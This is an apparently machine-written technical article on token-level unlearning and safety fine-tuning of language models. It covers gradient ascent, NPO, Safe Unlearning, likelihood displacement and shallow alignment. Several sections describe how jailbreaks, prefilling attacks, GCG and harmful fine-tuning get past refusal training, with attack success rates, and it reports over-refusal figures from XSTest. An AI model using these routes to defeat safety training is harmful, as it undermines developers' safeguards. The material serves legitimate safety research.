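# Token-level unlearning of unsafe continuations in language models

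## How safety training acts on the tokens of a response

Token-level unlearning is a kind of safety training for language models, which read and write in tokens (words or pieces of words). Most safety training rates whole responses as better or worse than one another. Token-level methods instead lower the probability of particular tokens in harmful answers. Many also raise the probability of tokens in safe answers, each by an amount that depends on how much that token contributes to refusing. The first penalties of this sort date from 2019. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent and elaborate version, gives every token of a safe answer its own weight and penalises only selected positions in a harmful one.

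### Probabilities, logits and the gradient

A model writes one token at a time. Its context is the request plus whatever it has already written of the response, and from that context it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

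The probabilities of the possible next tokens each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the context "The quick brown fox". If every token were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.00003. Training should make "jumps" the most likely next token.

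The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For example, a response of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.324. Over a few hundred tokens the product becomes tiny, so in practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

Training needs a loss, a number that is small when the model does what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and each training step moves the model's parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for a single wanted token is just $-\log p$ of that token. Its gradient on the logits is very simple. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, differentiating gives

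$$\frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where the target $y$ is 1 for the wanted token and 0 for the others. (The full derivation, in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), is hardly longer.)

A toy model with only three tokens in its vocabulary is about to answer a harmful request. It gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "Certainly" 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.1. The table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, under two losses. One is cross-entropy with "Sorry" as the target. The other is cross-entropy on "Sure" with its sign reversed, which makes "Sure" less likely. This second method is called gradient ascent.

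| Token | Before | Gradient, training towards "Sorry" | After | Gradient, penalising "Sure" | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.41 | +0.40 | 0.44 |
| Certainly | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.44 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.12 |

Training towards "Sorry" triples its probability. It also lowers the logits of "Sure" and "Certainly" in proportion to their current probabilities, as *KLOD* (2026) points out. The loss has no separate term for either word, but their probabilities fall because all the probabilities must add up to 1. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes this as an implicit form of suppression.

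The penalty on "Sure" works much less well. Most of the probability removed from "Sure" moves to "Certainly", which was already the most likely alternative and now narrowly becomes the most likely first word. The probability that the answer opens with either of these agreeable words falls only from 90% to 88%.

A second oddity of the penalty is that its target soon becomes impossible to reach. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that any loss on tokens has an implied target, found by subtracting the loss's gradient from the current probabilities. For the penalty on "Sure", the implied target starts at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After the single step in the table, the implied probability of "Sure" is about −0.12. No model can produce a negative probability, so training on the penalty never converges, and later methods replaced it with bounded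 losses.

In a real model, a training step changes the logits indirectly, by updating parameters that the model uses in every context. Training on one position of one response therefore affects the model's predictions elsewhere too. This is why a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse requests it was not trained on, but the same training can also make its ordinary prose worse.

### Removing knowledge and suppressing behaviour

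Unlearning is further training meant to remove a behaviour or a piece of knowledge from a model. The forget set contains examples of content the model should stop producing. Trainers often mix in a retain set of ordinary examples to preserve the model's general ability.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would restrict "machine unlearning" to the deletion of data. On their definition, the forget set is an exactly specified part of the original training data, and unlearning succeeds if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without that part. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests would then be alignment or suppression, not unlearning. Its scope depends on policy decisions, such as whether "bomb-making assistance" covers only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well.

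They have a point, particularly as the harmful answers in a safety forget set may never have been in the original training data. But usage has gone the other way. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and presents unlearning as the negative half of alignment, which stops a model from doing things.

The distinction still matters when interpreting a good result. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that leave it in place and restrict the output. They collect evidence that gradient ascent, though intended to remove knowledge, mostly suppresses it. In one study they cite, a model that no longer answered a question correctly did so again when given only part of the question. In another, an automated search for adversarial prompt endings recovered 54% of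 the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Light retraining on related but harmless data can also restore such knowledge.

The methods for unsafe responses mostly make a harmful answer less likely, and they give little reason to think that the model has lost the ability to write it. This suppression may be enough against a user who can only type requests, but it is a much weaker protection against someone who has the model's weights and can retrain it.

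Safety training data usually pair a preferred, safe response with a rejected, harmful response to the same harmful request. Many methods also keep a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and measure change against it. If the three-token model above is the reference, one step of the penalty changes the log-probability of "Sure" by log(0.44/0.60), or about −0.31.

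Training on such pairs can widen the gap between the probabilities of the whole preferred response and the whole rejected one. However, a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so lowering just one of them can widen the gap. Suppose training cuts the probability of one token in the rejected response from 0.5 to 0.005. The whole response becomes a hundred times less likely, but the probabilities of its other tokens have not changed. If an attacker gets the model past that one token, the continuation (everything from there to the end of the response) is as likely as it was before training. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a wide gap between two responses does not imply a low probability of unsafe tokens at every position where they could occur.

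### Harmless words in harmful answers

The obvious remedy is to penalise every token of the rejected response. Suppose that someone asks how to read a sister's diary without her finding out, and that the rejected response runs:

> Sure. Wait until your sister has left for school, take the diary out of the drawer, and put it back at the same angle before she comes home.

A strict reader might mark only "take", "diary", "same" and "angle" as harmful among these 28 words, and even they are harmless in most other sentences. Three of the other words are "the". A penalty on the whole response also trains the model not to write "the" after "take" or "for school" after "has left". The model uses the parameters behind those phrases to write a children's story or a note to a teacher.

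In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) call the two sorts of token forget-specific and structural. They argue that penalising structural tokens does nothing for forgetting and risks damaging general language ability. The work that Ren and colleagues review provides some indirect evidence for this. Models keep more of their general ability when the sentences in the retain set have the same grammatical structure as those in the forget set, probably because the retain loss then repairs the harmless tokens that the forget loss has damaged.

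Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled the words of 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts and counted only 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words as harmful. The word figure is rough, because their rule marks every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence, which in the diary example would include "school" and "drawer". They had first tried marking the words to which an uncensored and a safety-trained version of one model gave very different probabilities, but they dropped this method after checking the labels by hand and finding them unreasonable. That should reduce confidence in unlearning methods that choose their tokens by comparing two models, although those methods use different models and have a different purpose.

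The methods differ mainly in how they answer three questions. One is which tokens of a rejected response to penalise. A method needs to spare the harmless words and also account for likely alternatives to the tokens it penalises, because suppressing "Sure" achieves very little if "Certainly" remains likely.

Another question is how to divide credit among the tokens of a preferred response. In "I cannot help with that", the refusal is clearest at "cannot". The opening "I" could also have led to "I would start with the drawer", so a score computed for each token separately may give it little weight. But the refusal began with that "I", and a model that opens with "Sure" may never reach "cannot". Deciding how much an early token contributed to an outcome that appears only later is called credit assignment in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

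Unlearning must also protect the rest of the model, usually with a retain set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that a model should keep every fact unconnected with the forget target, a set far larger than any list and defined only by implication. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) worked on stopping models from reciting songs and books. They found that the choice of examples for the forget set determines both what a model can unlearn and what else gets damaged. Li and colleagues use no retain set and instead add a penalty on the length of the loss's gradient.

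### Measuring the result

Four measures recur in this literature, one for safety and three for what safety training may cost.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful help that a judge, human or automatic, counts as successful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares it with the same model's rate of unsafe answers to the unmodified requests, because the model answers some of those requests unsafely without any attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that rates from studies with different judges, prompts or counting rules may not be comparable at all.

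*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability as the next token. Of the models Li and colleagues trained further, Gemma-3-1B started at 38.70% and the much larger Qwen-3.5-27B at 84.48%.

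*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests common sense about everyday events. It gives the model a short description, such as the opening of a how-to article, and four possible endings, one of which is right. People choose correctly 95.6% of the time; the same two models initially scored 57.23% and 83.40%.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how best to gut a fish or how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. One early version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright. A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. It might also do well on MMLU, because the test takes whichever of four letters the model rates likeliest as its answer, so the model can't refuse.

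## 2019 to 2024: from token penalties to bounded contrastive losses

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) introduced a token penalty to stop language models from repeating themselves. In one example, the model continued a sentence about the languages in a song by repeating "Portuguese" dozens of times. When the model always chose the most likely next word, about 44% of the four-word sequences in its text were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

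Their remedy, unlikelihood training, keeps the standard loss for the correct next token. For each unwanted token with probability $p$, it adds

$$-\log(1-p)$$

This term is about 0.92 when $p$ is 0.6 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, and it never falls below zero. Its gradient with respect to the unwanted token's logit is $p$, so the gradient shrinks as the token becomes less likely and training can converge.

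The floor doesn't control where the probability goes. In the three-word example of "Sure" (0.6), "Certainly" (0.3) and "Sorry" (0.1), one step of this penalty on "Sure" changes the probabilities to about 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13, which makes "Certainly" the most likely word. Researchers didn't begin to suppress the likely alternatives as well until much later.

Welleck and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the unwanted tokens. The broad rule penalised every word that had already appeared in the passage, unless it was the correct next word. This reduced the duplicates to 28% but slightly raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting real text, from 25.6 to 26.9. The narrow rule had the model write its own continuations and penalised only the words in repeated phrases. It reduced duplicates to 14% without raising perplexity. The comparison slightly favours the narrow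 rule, which targets almost exactly what the test measures. Still, it is early evidence that penalising fewer, better-chosen tokens does less damage to the model.

In the same year He and Glass used a related method, negative training, against malicious replies in dialogue models.

The unlikelihood penalty is still in use. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, applied it during pretraining. Developers usually filter toxic documents out of pretraining data, which makes models worse at recognising toxicity. Their method, SLUNG, keeps the documents and changes the loss on high-risk tokens. One version masks these tokens so that they add nothing to the loss, and the other applies the unlikelihood penalty to them. In both versions, the high-risk tokens remain as context for the harmless tokens that follow.

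The researchers continued pretraining OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about 4 billion tokens, some 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Both versions recognised toxic comments better and generated less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way.

Masking degraded the model less than the penalty did. Wang and colleagues penalised only sentences that their classifier rated as almost certainly toxic, because penalising the doubtful ones slightly degraded the model. Even then, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9 with the penalty, against 17.1 with masking. The classifier labelled whole sentences, so each "the" in a toxic sentence received the same penalty as an insult, which may explain some of the difference.

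### Gradient ascent and its collapse

The first work on unlearning in language models used a cruder loss with no lower bound. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used gradient ascent on memorised text, such as personal details, to remove it without retraining the model from scratch. At first this seemed to work well.

The experiments targeted 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, had memorised. Training stopped once a model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. After forgetting 32 passages at once, the largest model's average score on nine benchmarks fell from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model's score fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, and it lost most of its ability in dialogue. Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but forgetting the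 same passages in four successive batches did almost no harm.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied the method to harmful answers. They argued that it suits developers who have examples of bad answers but can't afford to collect good ones. They also expected large models to have enough spare capacity to tolerate it.

In a trial on OPT-1.3B, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful answers to harmful questions. Presumably it had become unlikely to produce the particular answers in the forget set but could still produce many others. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful questions with only whitespace or gibberish. By then it also failed to answer ordinary questions properly. When asked which language everyone in Europe speaks, it repeatedly wrote "Answer:".

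Yao and colleagues then added a term that kept the model's predictions on ordinary questions close to the original model's, an early form of retain loss. With this term, the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B fell from 54% to 2% on the training questions and from 51.5% to 1% on new ones. Most replies to harmful questions were still whitespace or nonsense. Yao and colleagues accepted this as the best possible result without examples of good answers. However, a low rate of harmful answers can reveal little about the quality of a model's replies, because a broken model can score as well as one that politely refuses.

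The collapse follows from the gradient. Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, which is −0.5 when $p$ is 0.6, −4.6 when $p$ is 0.01 and −13.8 when $p$ is one in a million. It has no lowest value. The gradient on the unwanted token's logit is $1-p$, so the push grows as the token disappears:

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from unlikelihood training ($p$) | Push from gradient ascent ($1-p$) |
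|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Once a model has almost stopped producing a token, lowering that token's probability further has no benefit, but each training step still changes parameters that the model uses for all its other text. Gradient ascent keeps making these changes at full strength for every token in the forget set, including common words such as "the". It works only if researchers stop training in time, as Jang and colleagues did.

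It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. The researchers found no pattern across tasks that predicted the best stopping point.

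Gradient ascent can also undo earlier safety training. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, Sweeney (2026) taught small models a set of secret codes, trained them to refuse requests connected with the codes, and then tried to remove the codes. He measured the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying, rescaled so that 0 was the model just before unlearning and 1 was a model given the same safety training without ever learning the codes. After gradient ascent, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored between −33 and −55, depending on the settings, even though the loss included terms for preserving skills and safety. The negative scores mean that refusal weakened, but they can't be converted into a refusal rate because their unit is the gap between the two comparison models. A bounded loss that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024 did much less damage, with an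 average score of −1.33.

Sweeney's explanation is that safety training leaves the model near a low point of the safety loss. Small moves in any direction therefore raise that loss only slightly, but long moves along a steeply curved direction raise it a lot, and gradient ascent has no mechanism for avoiding such directions.

### Half of a preference loss

The bounded loss came from work on human preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request. For a request $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

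$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls toward zero as the preferred response's ratio grows relative to the rejected response's.

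A forget set has rejected responses but need not have preferred ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore deleted the preferred half of the formula. Writing $r$ for the remaining ratio, $\pi_\theta(y^-|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)$, they obtained Negative Preference Optimization (NPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$$

The second form follows from the first because $\sigma(-t) = 1/(1+e^{t})$. DPO and NPO are both contrastive losses, but DPO compares two responses, while NPO compares two models' probabilities for the same response.

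The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss above zero, which it approaches as the response becomes less likely. Without the 1, the loss would be $2\log r$, and minimizing it would be gradient ascent again, apart from constants. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also attributes NPO's greater stability to this lower bound.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient. NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

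$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

At the start of training $r$ is 1, so $w$ is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As $r$ falls, $w$ shrinks at a rate that depends heavily on $\beta$, because $r$ is a ratio of probabilities for a whole response and small changes in each token's probability multiply together. The table assumes a response of 200 tokens.

| Ratio $r$ | Average loss of probability per token | Weight at $\beta=1$ | Weight at $\beta=0.1$ |
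|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 11% | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0.18 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 21% | $2\times10^{-20}$ | 0.02 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the push nearly vanishes by the time each token has lost a tenth of its probability, which is far too soon. At 0.1, a common setting, it lasts long enough to be useful. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 throughout, and the problems of gradient ascent return.

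Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters a distance proportional to the number of steps, whereas under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. The choice of when to stop training therefore matters much less under NPO.

The TOFU experiments used Llama 2 7B and compared each unlearned model with one trained without data on the fictional authors to be forgotten. A method passed if a statistical test found no clear difference between the two models. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a heavier weight on the retain loss, it could also forget 50% and 90%. Models trained with NPO gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, while those trained with gradient ascent tended to produce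 gibberish.

That is an improvement, but NPO applies a single weight to the whole response. In the answer about the sister's diary, the push on "the" fades at the same rate as the push on "diary". The loss limits the total damage but does not steer it away from harmless words, and in this respect NPO is less of a token-level method than the 2019 unlikelihood penalty.

SimNPO, a simplified version from later in 2024, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability of the response by its length $|y|$:

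$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is an optional margin. Dividing by the length keeps long responses from losing their weight merely because many small changes multiply together. Dropping the reference model matters most at the start of training. NPO starts with a weight of 1 on every response, including those the model would hardly ever have written. In SimNPO, with $\beta$ at 1 and no margin, the starting weight is 0.67 for a response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5, but only 0.10 if that probability is 0.05. (The gradient is also divided by the length.) More of the training therefore goes to responses the model is likely to give. But like NPO, SimNPO has one weight per response.

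### Safe Unlearning

A fluent wrong answer is a good outcome when a model unlearns an invented author's biography, but safety training should teach the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a burglary. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore combined the NPO loss on harmful answers with cross-entropy on refusals and on ordinary dialogues. They called this Safe Unlearning and described it as a minor extension of NPO. They were more interested in whether a model that unlearns a few harmful answers would stop giving others.

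They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and paired each with a refusal from GPT-4o and a harmful answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B. They added 1,000 ordinary dialogues as a retain set. The training data contained no jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training).

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on 100 other HarmBench requests. "Refusals only" is the same training without the penalty on harmful answers.

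| Attack | Mistral 7B before | Refusals only | Safe Unlearning | Llama 3.1 8B before | Refusals only | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 67 | 34 | 1 | 25 | 17 | 0 |
| Ten handwritten jailbreaks | 74.2 | 27.3 | 1.7 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN (search for readable jailbreaks) | 94 | 77 | 4 | 91 | 78 | 1 |
| GCG (search for a string to append) | 87 | 84 | 5 | 73 | 68 | 4 |
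| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 73 | 65 | 26 | 80 | 69 | 15 |
| Prefilling (answer begins with harmful words) | 92 | 85 | 0 | 87 | 88 | 0 |

The starting figures may be somewhat inflated, because Zhang, Yang and colleagues had already trained the "before" models on the ordinary dialogues, and such training can weaken a model's safeguards. This doesn't affect the gap between the other two columns. Training on refusals alone did little against the automated attacks, but adding the penalty brought most of the rates below 6%.

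They attribute the gap to jailbreaks changing the request more than the answer. A jailbreak can make a request look quite different from anything in training, so a model that has learned only to recognise harmful requests may miss it. The harmful answer stays much the same however the request is disguised, so a penalty on the answer still applies.

They attribute the effect on new requests to similarities among harmful answers. These answers share practical steps, such as using a false ID, and stock openings, such as "Here are some steps". The model's internal representations of harmful answers also cluster together, apart from those of harmless ones. Training lowered the probability of "criminal" in an answer about hiring a hitman, a request outside the training set, from 0.51 to 0.00004. The probability of "Here" as the first word fell to almost zero for an answer about sabotaging a laboratory,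 but was still 0.93 for an answer about Japanese business etiquette.

The prefilling result is evidence that the model learned more than not to begin a harmful answer, which these probabilities alone could not show. The attack supplies the beginning of the answer, and the judge still found no harmful answers. This does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. The judge also checked only for harm, so it would have passed a garbled continuation as well as a refusal.

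General ability barely changed, with MMLU scores falling by less than one percentage point on either model. Llama also gave helpful replies to 97 of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how cash machines work. However, both models refused more of the safe but suspicious-looking questions in XSTest. Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 29.6%, and Mistral's from 2.8% to 7.2%. When Llama was trained with another method, Circuit Breaker, which disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful answers, attack success rates were similar but it refused only 5.2% of those safe questions. The penalty on harmful answers is therefore effective, but at least in this form it is not clearly the best choice.

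Safe Unlearning did worst against PAIR. Many of the failures came from open-ended requests, such as one for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was exaggerated. Building a pipe bomb takes fairly few steps, and a forget set can cover many of them, but there are too many ways to write a dishonest article for a forget set to cover them as well.

Safe Unlearning is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. *JPU* (2026) uses a collection of actual jailbreaks in training and reports lower attack success than Safe Unlearning on nearly every attack it tested.

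### When both responses become less likely

Safe Unlearning trains on the refusal and the harmful answer separately. DPO trains only on the difference between their log-probabilities, so its loss can fall even when the refusal becomes less likely. Suppose both log-probabilities start at −10. If the refusal's falls to −12 and the harmful answer's to −20, the difference grows from 0 to 8 and the loss falls, but the refusal is now about seven times less likely than before. The lost probability must have gone to other responses.

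Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Others had attributed it to the models' limited capacity, to earlier fine-tuning, or to training on several examples or on responses of several tokens. The paper showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues asked small models whether they agreed with a statement and used DPO to train them to prefer "No" to "Never". In Gemma 2B the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to as little as 0.44 during training, and in OLMo 1B from 0.85 to 0.01. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

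This happens because of how a model computes its logits. A token's logit is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one representing the context and the other the token, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. DPO moves the context's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, including the part that makes them both negative answers.

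A toy example with two numbers per token shows the effect. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −0.5), with probabilities of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30. "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1). A step of size 1 in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. The new probabilities are about 0.56 for "No", 0.02 for "Never" and 0.43 for "Yes". The loss has improved because "No" is now 35 times as likely as "Never", up from 13 times, but the opposite answer, "Yes", has also become more likely.

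The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B solely to make them refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred to compliance, using a reward model to break ties. Both models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and DPO was in effect training the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on new prompts.

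To find the pairs responsible, they scored how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. They summed the representations across all tokens in each response, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the inner product of the preferred response's sum with itself. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement, while the number of differences between the two texts did not predict displacement.

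Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores let DPO raise refusal rates as intended. Training on the original data with an added cross-entropy term for the preferred response also prevented the fall in refusal rates, but raised them by less. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models also caused no displacement.

The risk of displacement therefore depends on the data as much as on the loss. Pairs that contrast a clear refusal with a detailed harmful answer are much safer than pairs of refusals with slightly different wording. DPO often works well in practice, which suggests that the lost probability usually goes to responses that are just as good. Even so, a falling DPO loss is not evidence that a model has become more likely to refuse, and later methods don't rely only on the gap between preferred and rejected responses. DOOR, from 2025, combines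 a separate loss for refusal with an NPO penalty, and one version also weights each refusal token individually.

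## 2024 to 2025: refusals that depend on the first tokens, and the first token weights

Most refusals begin with one of a few stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training changes little beyond these opening words, and they call this shallow safety alignment.

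The researchers first tested base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 16.4% when the researchers started the model's answers with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same openings reduced the rate from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%, respectively. Base models have already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed on normal tests just by making these openings more likely.

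They then measured how much the safety-trained and base models differ at each token position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over all possible next tokens, weighted by the safety-trained model's probabilities. It is zero if the models agree. When both models were given harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

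Prefilling attacks exploit the fact that refusals depend on the first tokens of the answer. Starting the answer with five harmful tokens raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from near zero to 42.1%, and forty tokens raised it to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap, because it rates responses that the model itself writes. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises what it would write there.

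### Recovering from a harmful opening

To fix this, they trained the model on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. In the diary example, a training text might read "Wait until your sister has left for I cannot help with that." Nobody would write this naturally, but it teaches the model to refuse from a position it would otherwise never see in training.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such examples. The refusal came at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer otherwise. Ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers received 80% of the weight in the loss. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

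| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The MMLU score hardly changed, from 46.3% to 46.6%, while the score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The prefilling results are the most impressive but the least surprising, because the attack closely resembles the training examples. The GCG results are better evidence that the benefit extends to other attacks, though the model still failed fairly often against GCG.

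The training also gave little protection against someone who can retrain the model on harmful examples. With the original Llama 2 7B Chat, six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples were enough to raise the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The first few tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a separate loss for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It multiplies each token's cross-entropy gradient by

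$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the rest. If training makes a token ten times likelier, its weight falls to 0.02 at the third position but only to 0.89 at the tenth.

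After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. Performance fell only slightly on two of three ordinary tasks, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. These weights depend on a token's position and how far its probability has changed, not on its meaning, so they protect "I cannot" only because refusals usually come at the start of a response.

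### Why later positions learn less

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces shallow alignment to the gradients, and argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal for two reasons. An early token depends on a shorter context, so its gradient passes through a shorter chain of computations. Early tokens are also part of the context for every later one, so the losses at later positions add to the gradient on the parameters that shape the opening.

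Another, simpler reason is probably that cross-entropy has a large gradient only where the model predicts badly. A base model gives a low probability to "I cannot" after a harmful request. Once those words are in place, it predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, so the gradient there is small. When Qi and colleagues did the reverse and trained a safe model on harmful answers, the loss and gradient were also largest in the first few positions.

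Bach and colleagues looked for unfinished learning by counting base-favoured tokens, which the base model rates as more likely than the safety-trained model does. They counted about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones at the start of a response, and about 35 and 25 from the fifteenth position on. The most common were mostly punctuation, formatting and ordinary words.

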